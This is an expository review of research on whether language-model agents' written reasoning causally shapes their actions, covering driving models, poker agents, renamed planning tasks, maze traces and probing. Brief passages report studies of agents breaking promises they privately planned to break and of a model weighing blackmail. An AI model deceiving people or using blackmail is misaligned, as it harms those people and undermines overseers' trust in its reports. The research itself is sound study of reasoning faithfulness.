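*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing separately trained models can't show what a single model does with its written reasoning. A model trained without reasoning may learn another way to reach the same score, so equal scores don't show that a model trained with reasoning ignores it.

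The objection is right about the main comparison, but Song and colleagues also ran one edit on a fixed model. They replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let it finish the plan. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. If the model had regularly followed the wrong decisions, the score should have dropped much further. However, they tested only one edit on one model, and the score measures driving quality rather than how much the plan changed.

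Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four existing models and measured that movement directly. They removed the reasoning, replaced it with filler of the same length, or changed the driving decision in one of three ways. *Swap* inserted a decision from another scene. *Mistake* had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. *Negate* used a fixed template to reverse it. For each edit *T* and scene *s*, they calculated

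Δ(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self),

where D is the average distance between two trajectories, a_self is the trajectory from the unedited reasoning, and the others come from the edited and paraphrased versions. Subtracting the paraphrase effect removes the model's reaction to mere rewording. The researchers also blanked the cameras to see how far each model's trajectory moved when it lost a major input. The values below are in metres, averaged over scenes from two driving datasets, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

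| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
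| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. ORION's design may explain part of this, since its planner receives a vector computed for a special planning token rather than the written text. AutoVLA has no such separation, because it produces its trajectory tokens directly after the reasoning.

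Alpamayo-1.5 behaved in almost the opposite way. Deleting its reasoning moved the trajectory by half a centimetre on average, but changing the decision moved it by 48 to 64 centimetres, or 14% to 19% of the camera effect. Deleting the text alone would therefore have suggested that the model ignored it. The model probably recovered much the same decision from its other inputs when the text was missing, but gave the text some weight when it conflicted with those inputs. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture without the extra reinforcement learning, responded strongly to only one of the three changes in meaning.

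These figures measure how far the trajectory moved but not which way, so they can't establish that a car went right when the edited text described it going right. Manalu and colleagues checked direction only with unedited reasoning. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side named in the model's reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and in 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

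How well a model's words matched its trajectory therefore did not show how much the trajectory depended on them. AutoVLA's words predicted its trajectory well, but changing their meaning hardly changed where the car went. The words and the trajectory may both have followed from the same inputs, such as the driving instruction in the prompt. Alpamayo-1.5 depended more on the content of its words, but its stated direction barely predicted where the car went. The measure may exaggerate this failure, because some of the model's sentences describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and on a bend the curve of the road could easily outweigh the nudge. A better test would reverse the stated direction in the same scene and check whether the trajectory shifts toward the new direction.

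In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the camera images, such as a truck that the model had given as its reason. The models' new reasoning consistently left out the object. But in one case Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left while its trajectory stayed nearly the same, so the reasoning did not determine the action.

Other experiments also found only a weak link between written reasoning and actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as a model had either the images or the vehicle's history. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They trained a planner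 that scored 18% higher on their measure of faithfulness than one trained only to reduce trajectory error, and 4% higher than one trained with current alignment methods. This suggests that the strength of the link depends partly on training.

An agent's actions may depend on some words in its written reasoning and not on others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises an experiment, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, in which researchers corrupted the written reasoning of a robot-control model. The model's success depended on the names of objects, but not on the order of the steps or on spatial terms. If the container agent worked this way, "letter" in its plan would help cause the action, while "nearest" and "then" would not.

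### State lines, plan lines and decisions

An agent's text often repeats the same information in a line about the state, a plan based on it and a final decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changed only the lines about the state. Its agents reasoned about which files to move when some were locked. After an agent had written its plan, the researchers reversed its explicit statements about whether a particular file was locked. As a control, they put the original words in capital letters.

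The edit had a clear effect inside the models. For Qwen3-8B, a score for how strongly its activations represented the file as locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, compared with 8.3 for the control. The command to move the file also became more likely, but the most likely command almost never changed. When the edited text described a locked file as unlocked, neither model ever moved it.

One example suggests that this happened because the edit left later conclusions unchanged. The edited text listed the file alpha.log as unlocked, but its conclusions still included "don't touch" and listed another file as the only unlocked one. The agent acted in line with those conclusions. The researchers note that they edited the text after the agent had finished planning, so the experiment tests how the agent uses the completed text when it acts, not how it arrived at its plan. In the container task, a similar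 edit would change "Here: creature, letter" but leave "pick up the letter" in place. An agent that still grabbed the letter could be relying entirely on its text.

Replacing the whole line of reasoning has a larger effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) transplanted reasoning that had led to a different action and then made the agent choose. The agent gave the action associated with the transplanted text a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original action only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence that supported the agent's preferred action raised the average probability of that action from 0.757 to 0.989, while a neutral sentence, used for comparison, changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. The text had less influence as the agent came to prefer one action more strongly, so an edit made late in the reasoning will tend to understate how much the text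 mattered earlier.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker-playing agents to examine two steps separately: from the reasoning to a stated decision, and from that decision to the action. Poker decisions can be checked fairly objectively by comparing *equity*, the chance of winning the hand, with the *pot odds*, the share of the resulting pot that the player would have to pay to stay in. Wang's reference rule was to fold if equity was lower than the pot odds, raise if it was clearly higher and call if the two were close.

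The agents almost always carried out the decisions they stated. When they had to write the decision on a separate line, their action contradicted it in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek-v4-pro. When software tried to extract the decision from free text, the measured contradiction rates were 22% to 33%, mostly because the software picked up actions that the agent had considered and rejected. Some of the unfaithfulness reported in other studies could be due to similar extraction errors.

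The reasoning led to the stated decision much less reliably. Wang tested this step only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of its 791 decisions, 60.6% agreed with the reference action. In 65% of the errors that Wang could classify, the agent gave reasonable inputs and the correct rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted them. If the classified errors were typical, the agent made this mistake in roughly a quarter of all its decisions.

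In one hand, the agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. Its written rule was to raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. The agent correctly calculated the threshold as 0.30, but judged that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and called. In 97% of the misapplications, the agent should have raised under the rule but did something more cautious. Random arithmetic errors wouldn't be so one-sided. A general preference for caution seems to have influenced these decisions more than the written rule did.

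The prompt also told the agent to write the line containing the rule and supplied its exact wording, so the line is less a report of the agent's own reasoning than it appears. Wang observed the text without editing it, so the close match between decisions and actions doesn't prove that the decision line caused the action. The model could have determined both beforehand. Changing "call" to "raise" on that line would have tested this.

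*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, found a similar difference between kinds of text in repeated games. Agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the games with the most deception, agents had privately planned more than 90% of the public promises they broke, so their plans were a better guide to their actions than their announcements were. This study also observed the text without editing it, so it shows that plans and actions agreed but not whether the plans caused the actions.

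### When the text is the only memory

Edits to driving models may have small effects because the models can still see the road and their own recent movement. Chittepu and colleagues instead tested agents that see a short state, maintained by a program, in place of the episode's history, so information missing from the state is often unavailable to the model. They hid one group of the state's fields from the model at a time, while the program kept updating the complete state, and measured how often the agent completed household and science tasks.

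Hiding a single group reduced success for seven of the eight groups. The largest drop, 36.1 percentage points, came from hiding the fields that tracked progress through the task. Hiding recent observations reduced success by 29.3 points, and hiding the record of places already searched reduced it by 29.1. The drops were smaller for what the agent was carrying (8.5 points) and where it was (5.2). Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, but the prompt also contained the goal, so the agents may well have depended on it without needing this copy.

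The agents did not write most about the fields they most needed. In the household tasks, they needed the progress field more than the target or goal, but progress accounted for only 2.4% of all references to the state in their reasoning and actions, compared with 22.8% for the target or goal.

In tasks that required cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agents found the object and picked it up, but then kept cleaning it until they ran out of steps, as we would expect if they normally read "clean" to mean that the object needs no more cleaning. This behavior is much stronger evidence of what the word meant to the model than an equally large drop caused by random wandering would have been.

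These results concern text that the model reads but didn't write. They show that an agent can depend heavily on a written state when it has no other record of the past, but not that it would depend as much on its own description of a room it can still see.

### Ignored edits and misread words

An edit may also have little effect because the new text looks out of place. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. It inserted sentences written by the researchers or taken from another model or context, and most had little effect on what the model did next. When the same model instead wrote alternative sentences at that point in its own reasoning, its plan changed more often. The inserted sentences tended to clash with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly corrected for them.

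This matters for the driving results because Manalu and colleagues used a separate language model to rewrite the decisions. Their paraphrase control accounts for the effect of new wording, but not for the possibility that a model discounted an edited decision because it conflicted with the rest of the context. Some null results hold even with the better method, in which the model itself generates the alternatives. In *Thought Branches*, sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the model's behaviour under this method, although a reader would probably have taken them for the motive behind the blackmail.

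When an edit changes the action, the text is a cause, but the model may still process it differently from how a person would understand it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank's remark that such tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its internal workings. The number-sequence program that adds ten to everything it writes would pass any test based on deleting or corrupting the text. A trained planner can also benefit from a written trace whose content is wrong.

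The direction of an effect is better evidence than its size that a model uses words with their ordinary meaning. The assistant that calculated 6% and the agents that kept cleaning behaved as you would expect from the ordinary meaning of the changed or missing text. If the container agent grabs the creature whenever its plan names the creature, it probably uses that word much as we do. But the creature is also the first item listed in Basket A, so a model that had learned to treat "creature" as a code for the first item would behave the same way until someone changed the order of the list.

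## Experiments that change what the words mean

If an experimenter changes "letter" to "creature" in one plan, both words keep their usual meanings in the rest of the prompt. Researchers can also change the vocabulary itself by renaming a task's actions and relations consistently in the rules and the problem, while leaving everything else unchanged.

In the container task, the prompt could replace "grab" with "admire" and explain that admiring an object moves it from the container to the agent's hand. The puzzle would have the same states, legal actions and solutions, so a planner that used only this structure would do just as well. A planner that relied on associations with "grab" learned from human writing would lose that help, and its associations with "admire" might cause errors.

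A drop in accuracy after renaming shows only that the model needed something it had learned about the old word, which may not be the word's human meaning. Accuracy would also drop if the model had learned in training to use "grab" as a private code for something people have no word for. To find out whether what the model learned resembles the human meaning, researchers have to look at which new names lower accuracy the most.

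### Mystery Blocksworld

Much of this research uses Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand holds one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top of it. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down a block on the table, stack a block on another or unstack it.

Drew McDermott put a disguised domain into a 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on any particular domain, as *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and others, applies the same idea to Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading English words, and a randomised version uses meaningless strings. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and A has to end up on B. (The strings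 in the last column are only illustrations.)

| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A is on B | A craves B | A zk4 B |
| First action | pick up A | attack A | p9w A |
| Second action | stack A on B | overcome A from B | t3q A B |

The prompt gives the conditions and effects of every action under its new name, so it still contains everything needed to solve the puzzle.

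Early models failed almost completely when the names were changed. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems without a worked example, but only one under misleading names and none under random strings. *PlanBench* attributes such results to pattern matching rather than reasoning. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained specifically for planning solved no renamed problems and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the ones in the prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% under misleading names and 37.3% under random strings, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

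### Newer models on renamed tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new ones in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Each model had one attempt at each problem in its standard form and one at a version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. A program then checked whether each plan worked.

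| Model | Solved, standard names (of 360) | Solved, random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

For comparison, the best conventional planning program solved 234 problems in either form, because names don't affect it. Some models now solve nearly all of the easier PlanBench problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% on average across four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised.

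A model may score high on renamed problems by translating the new names back, so a high score doesn't show that it plans without human concepts. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning consistently identified the original domain from its structure in four domains, but never in the other four. Once the model had recognised Sokoban, for example, it could plan about boxes and walls as usual.

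Recognition doesn't seem to explain the score, though. Between the standard and renamed forms, the model's total fell by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134). Even in the second group, it may have translated individual actions, since a model can work out that a string means "load" without knowing which standard problem it is reading.

### Other explanations for the drop

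Replacing a common English word with a random string removes its meaning, but it also makes the name unfamiliar and usually lengthens it from one or two tokens to several. The prompt and the plan become longer, and the model has more chances to miscopy a name. Accuracy could fall for these reasons even if the model had never used the meaning of the original words. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on renamed problems, but some of the extra tokens may come from spelling out longer names.

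Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same, so the problems hadn't become harder, and the researchers attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. But the additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point, and some of these could be mistakes in reproducing strange names rather than mistakes about blocks. The sample was also small, and the 95% intervals for the original names (52–80%) and full replacement (26–55%) overlap slightly.

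Misleading English words are a better control because they are familiar. With them, o1-preview still lost 45 percentage points, so unfamiliar tokens can't be the whole explanation. It lost another 15 points with random strings. Unfamiliar tokens might explain that further drop, or o1-preview might have seen the misleading version in training, since that version had been public for two years.

Another control gives the model a dictionary for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) predicts that this should close much of the gap if the model can combine steps of reasoning. The dictionary makes the prompt longer and leaves the odd names in place, so any improvement would be evidence against prompt length and unfamiliar names as explanations for the gap. If accuracy stayed low, the model would probably be struggling to apply the translation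 at every step rather than to work it out.

The most informative comparison is between different sets of ordinary words. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles with 15 sets of new names. It solved 96% with the original names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones, depending on the set. It did worst when the names suggested pairs of opposite actions, such as opening and closing, or belonged together in another activity, such as gardening or a court case. It did better when the names had little to do with one another.

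Unfamiliarity can't easily explain why one set of common words is so much harder than another. The pattern is also evidence against a private code, because people would recognize the relations between words that caused the most trouble. The model apparently kept using what it knew about planting and harvesting when the task required something else. This is good evidence that inherited concepts affect planning, although it comes from one model, and the researchers didn't match the sets of names for length. Inherited meanings can also mislead an agent when nobody has renamed anything, as when a grid-world agent is drawn to a key it has no use for.

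One of the 15 sets used random strings, and QwQ-32B explicitly recognised that version of the task as Blocksworld. It then wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised task was in its training data. Random strings are a poor test of abstract planning if the model can recognise the problem, even though they look like the purest one.

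### How activations follow the new names

If a plan contains "attack A", the model's feature for the word "attack" might represent attacking, picking up a block, or neither. To find the feature, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the activations at each action's name over many puzzles, then subtracted the average for all four actions. This left whatever distinguished each action from the others.

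As the reasoning went on, these activations became more alike for words that named the same action. The pattern for "attack" came to resemble the patterns for other words that stood for picking up, until the similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. The original names changed in a similar way. The pattern for "pick up" started out unlike the shared one and grew closer to it. So after the model had reasoned for a while, "attack" in its plan seemed to mean what the prompt said it meant. A reader who knew the rules would understand the word the same way, and it would pass the match test on that reading.

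The evidence that the model used these patterns is weaker. Kharlapenko and colleagues took patterns from late in successful reasoning and mixed them into activations early in the reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points under some namings, and by less on average. From layer 20 onwards, patterns averaged across all the namings worked better than patterns from the same naming and much better than random vectors. In the first ten layers, even random vectors improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the random vectors disrupted the misleading meanings of the new words, which fits the poor results with gardening terms.

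They also replaced the activations at the action names. The model produced more correct solutions when the patterns were assigned to the right actions than when the same patterns were assigned to the wrong ones. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when they used a single vector for every action, so it must have got much of the information it needed from elsewhere in the text. Subtracting the patterns reduced accuracy by only 2.9 points more than the control did.

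### Learning a map from a list of words

Mystery Blocksworld comes with rules that define each new name. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave a model no definitions at all. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a four-by-four grid, moved at random from square to neighbouring square, and wrote down the word at each stop. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, read only the resulting list. To measure whether its activations reflected the grid, they calculated

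E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbouring words have similar activations. As the list grew, E fell, and the activations in later layers came to form a recognisable map of the grid. E reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a word that could come next.

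The old meanings didn't disappear. In another test, which placed the words on a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two were still close together in an early layer and far apart only in a later one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the normal weekly cycle still dominated the activations, and the new order appeared only in weaker directions. Even so, with enough examples the model followed the new order accurately. The test used the ordinary names of the days, so unfamiliar or longer names can't explain why the old order persisted. A researcher who looked only at the dominant pattern would have missed the one the task required.

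A model that has such a map can't necessarily use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a similar list, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. They mostly failed, reaching only about 40% even on the small grid. When the prompt instead stated the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%. This control serves much the same purpose as the dictionary for Mystery Blocksworld, and it rules out the possibility that the models couldn't learn the rule from examples.

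Lepori and colleagues call these representations largely "inert", meaning present but with no causal role in the response. That may be too strong, because they didn't test this by altering the maps. They also found that the activations reflected the grid less well at the words in the example pairs than at the words in the original list. Part of the problem may be that the map never reached the tokens where the model needed it. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which could reason in writing first, did better when the words lay along a line but still failed on grids. With explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models were almost perfect.

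In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Each example used a different arrangement of words, so the model couldn't copy its map from an earlier example. It contained a list from that arrangement, the pairs that illustrated the rule, and a correct answer.

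The examples didn't give the models a better map. A probe recovered which words were neighbours about equally well with and without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the part of the activations from which the probe read the map:

h ← h − Π(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average activation over all the words and Π picks out the directions that encode the map. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the right answer by more than the random erasure did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. In terms of the tests used here, match stayed about the same while use increased.

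Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the examples also helped in other ways, such as by letting the model eliminate candidate answers. Their control also can't rule out that erasing some other useful feature would do as much damage. Still, the result means that a planner can depend on a feature under one prompt but not under another. If researchers test whether an agent uses a feature on prompts without worked examples, their findings may not hold once its developers add them.

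### Search traces from the wrong maze

Researchers can also break the connection between a problem and the reasoning that follows it, instead of renaming the words in the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this in training. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and their training text came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell *n*, A\* calculates f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance to the goal. It repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest *f*. A trace of the search records each cell that A\* adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes with, along with the cell's *g* and *h*.

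The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write only the path, some to write the correct trace and then the path, and some to write a trace from a different maze before the correct path. A program checked every step of the traces the models wrote. The table gives results for models trained on mazes generated in two ways. None of these models had seen "cave-like" mazes in training.

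| Training mazes | Text before the path | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching corridors | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Branching corridors | Correct trace | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Branching corridors | Trace from another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Correct trace | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
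| Scattered walls | Trace from another maze | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

Training on traces greatly improved accuracy in the corridor mazes, even when the traces described the wrong maze. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, the model trained on mismatched corridor traces reached 99.5% accuracy but still never wrote a valid trace. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with scattered walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

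Levy and colleagues' view that text stores the state of a computation can't easily explain why the mismatched traces helped. Those traces contained no information about the mazes they were paired with in training, so training would not have taught the models to use the traces as a source of that information.

Extra computation is a more likely explanation. The model computes new activations at every token in a trace, whatever the token is, and can use them to work on the maze before it has to write the path. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots, but they gave the dots to a model that had learned to write ordinary reasoning. Training on traces from the wrong maze could also teach the model general facts, such as which coordinates are next to each other. The maze experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

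Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. As they increased the proportion of mismatched traces, accuracy fell and then recovered. One possible reason is that a model trained on a mixture can't distinguish reliable traces from unreliable ones.

These results show that a meaningful trace isn't necessary for better performance, but not that models trained on correct traces ignore what they write. On familiar mazes, nearly all of the corridor model's correct answers followed valid traces, though the share fell to 52% on the hardest mazes in a separate test. The validity check is also strict, since a single illegal step invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. Editing the traces would show whether a model trained on correct ones uses them.

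The small models had also not been trained on human language, so the words in a trace were arbitrary symbols to them. A pretrained model has already learned how words like "letter" and "left" are used, so it might rely on their meaning. But Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, on the mazes. If developers trained the container agent to write plans and its success rate rose, they would therefore need a comparison model trained on plans from other puzzles before attributing the improvement to the plans' content.

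## Probes for world state, plans and action values

Researchers who edit a plan or rename its words see only what the agent does next and must infer what its activations represent. Probes let them examine the activations directly. For example, just before the container agent picks up the letter, a probe can test whether its activations carry the information that the letter comes next. Probes supply most of the evidence on the match test, but their scores are easy to misread because they depend on which property the researcher looked for, how powerful the probe is and what the researcher compares the score with.

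### Training, scoring and controls

Suppose the property is that the letter is in the container where the agent stands. Each activation *h* in the training data has the label 1 if the letter is there and 0 if it isn't. The simplest probe is linear. It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where *w* contains a weight for every number in the activation, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* but leaves the language model alone. A non-linear probe is usually a tiny neural network, which can respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

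Accuracy is a poor score when one label is rare. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained probes to tell valid actions from invalid ones, and invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the examples. A probe that always answered "invalid" would be over 90% accurate and completely useless. They therefore used the F1 score,

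F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where *P* is the share of the probe's "valid" answers that are right and *R* is the share of valid actions that it finds. The useless probe scores zero.

Li and colleagues corrected for guessing in a different way. If *x* is the probe's score and β is the score of a program that guesses labels at random according to how common they are, their *recovery rate* is

max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%.

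A probe that scores 0.8 where guessing scores 0.6 has a recovery rate of 50%.

A probe can beat random guessing even if the language model never computed the answer, because the activations may contain most of the prompt in some form, and a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from that. A large probe trained on an encoded maze might learn to solve mazes, and its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the language model. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small, or by checking whether a larger one does better. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels, since a probe that learns those as well is probably just memorising. Another control is to compare the probe with a rule of thumb that needs no access to the model, such as always moving straight towards the goal. These controls don't remove the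 problem entirely, because even a weighted sum is a computation, so there is no sharp line between reading a property and working it out.

### Othello and the choice of label

The best-known lesson about labels comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. Kenneth Li and others (not the group behind the container task) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After 20 million lists, the model was nearly perfect at predicting legal moves, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

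The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly and small neural networks did well, so the model seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe then recovered the board almost perfectly.

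Suppose a feature is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight on this feature can separate black from white throughout a game. This is why the old labels failed with a linear probe. A small network can separate the colours by combining the feature with whose turn it is, so the non-linear probe was computing part of the answer itself.

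The researchers' first description of the board was therefore correct, but the model represented the board differently. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for "black" and "white" might have concluded that the model didn't represent the board at all. So a failed probe is evidence against only one label and one kind of probe, and the model may still encode a closely related feature that a simple rule would translate into the label. Othello is weak support for the idea that models compute in terms people have no words for, because "mine" and "yours" are ordinary concepts. Both groups also changed the board features and found that the predicted moves changed, which is evidence that the model also uses them.

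A probe can also be accurate when its label misdescribes what the model represents. In the container puzzle, a probe for "the object the goal requires next" would do well even if the model followed only the last-item rule. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to think of the alternative and then use puzzles in which the two give different answers.

Matsutani and colleagues survey later studies that found game states in models trained on chess, checkers and mazes. But these models can't describe the board in words, so nobody can compare the game states found in them with a written description.

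### What the container models keep

Li and colleagues probed models at the token from which each model predicts the next action. The models included two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Phi-3. Some received only two worked examples, while others were fine-tuned on 10,000 puzzles. The probes were two-layer networks. For questions about a particular object, the probes also received a vector representing that object.

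The table gives recovery rates for individual properties, arranged by the coarsest abstraction that needs them.

| Property | Needed for | Llama 2 13B, two examples | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of each container | Complete state only | 21.1% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| Contents of every container | Dynamics and rewards | 3.5% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Contents of every container in the goal | Dynamics and rewards | 11.1% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
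| Objects to hold at the end | Dynamics and rewards | 6.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Agent's position | Action values | 16.8% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Objects in hand | Action values | 32.0% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Objects in the container here | Action values | 44.0% | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| Containers still to visit | Action values | 0.0% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Next object | Best action | 11.6% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| Where the next object is | Best action | 17.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

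Fine-tuning made the information needed for good actions much easier to recover, but had almost no effect on the rest. Averages over whole levels show the same pattern. In the fine-tuned Llama 3, recovery was 88% for the properties that determine the best action, 73% for those that determine action values and 31% for those that preserve the dynamics. The last figure also includes the agent's position, and would be about 14% without it. The pattern held in a second task, in which the agent moved among rooms on a two-by-three grid.

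The last two rows of the table are the least surprising, since a model that picks the right action must have settled on an object and a direction. Recovering the agent's position and the objects in the container here shows more than that choice. Recovering the containers still to visit suggests planning ahead, though this row includes the next container as well as later ones. The probes don't seem to have computed much of this information themselves. With single-layer probes, recovery for Llama 2 13B fell to 81% for the objects here and 55% for the containers to visit, and the other scores hardly changed.

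At Basket A, a fine-tuned model's activation would probably encode the second position, the presence of the creature and the letter, and the letter as the next object. A planner might write several lines with the same content. But the names of the containers were hard to recover, so the model seems to represent "Location: Basket A" more like "second from the left". The difference would be hard to notice unless the containers were rearranged.

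Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models mostly discard the state of the wider world holds only for the activation they probed at the point of choice. They also tried reading an object's location from the activations at the tokens that name the object in the prompt. In the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, this gave 96% recovery, and adding the activation from the point of choice didn't help. When they tested whether an object was in the container at the agent's current location, the object's tokens gave only 42% recovery, but adding the activation from the point of choice raised this to 92%. So an object's location seems to stay at the tokens that name it, where the model can retrieve it later, and the model gathers only what it needs when it chooses. The poor recovery of the objects in hand should have a similar explanation, because an agent can't reliably put things down legally without information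 about what it is holding, and 97% of this model's actions were legal.

They also tested whether a property becomes readable once it matters to the task. Object colours are irrelevant in the original task, and a probe for "the object here is not blue" (or another colour) recovered nothing. In a version where the agent had to paint objects, the recovery rate rose to 38%, but the plain colour of each object stayed almost unreadable, at 2%. This is good evidence that training shapes features around the task, and it suggests that a probe for "what colour is the car?" could miss a feature that means "the car still needs painting".

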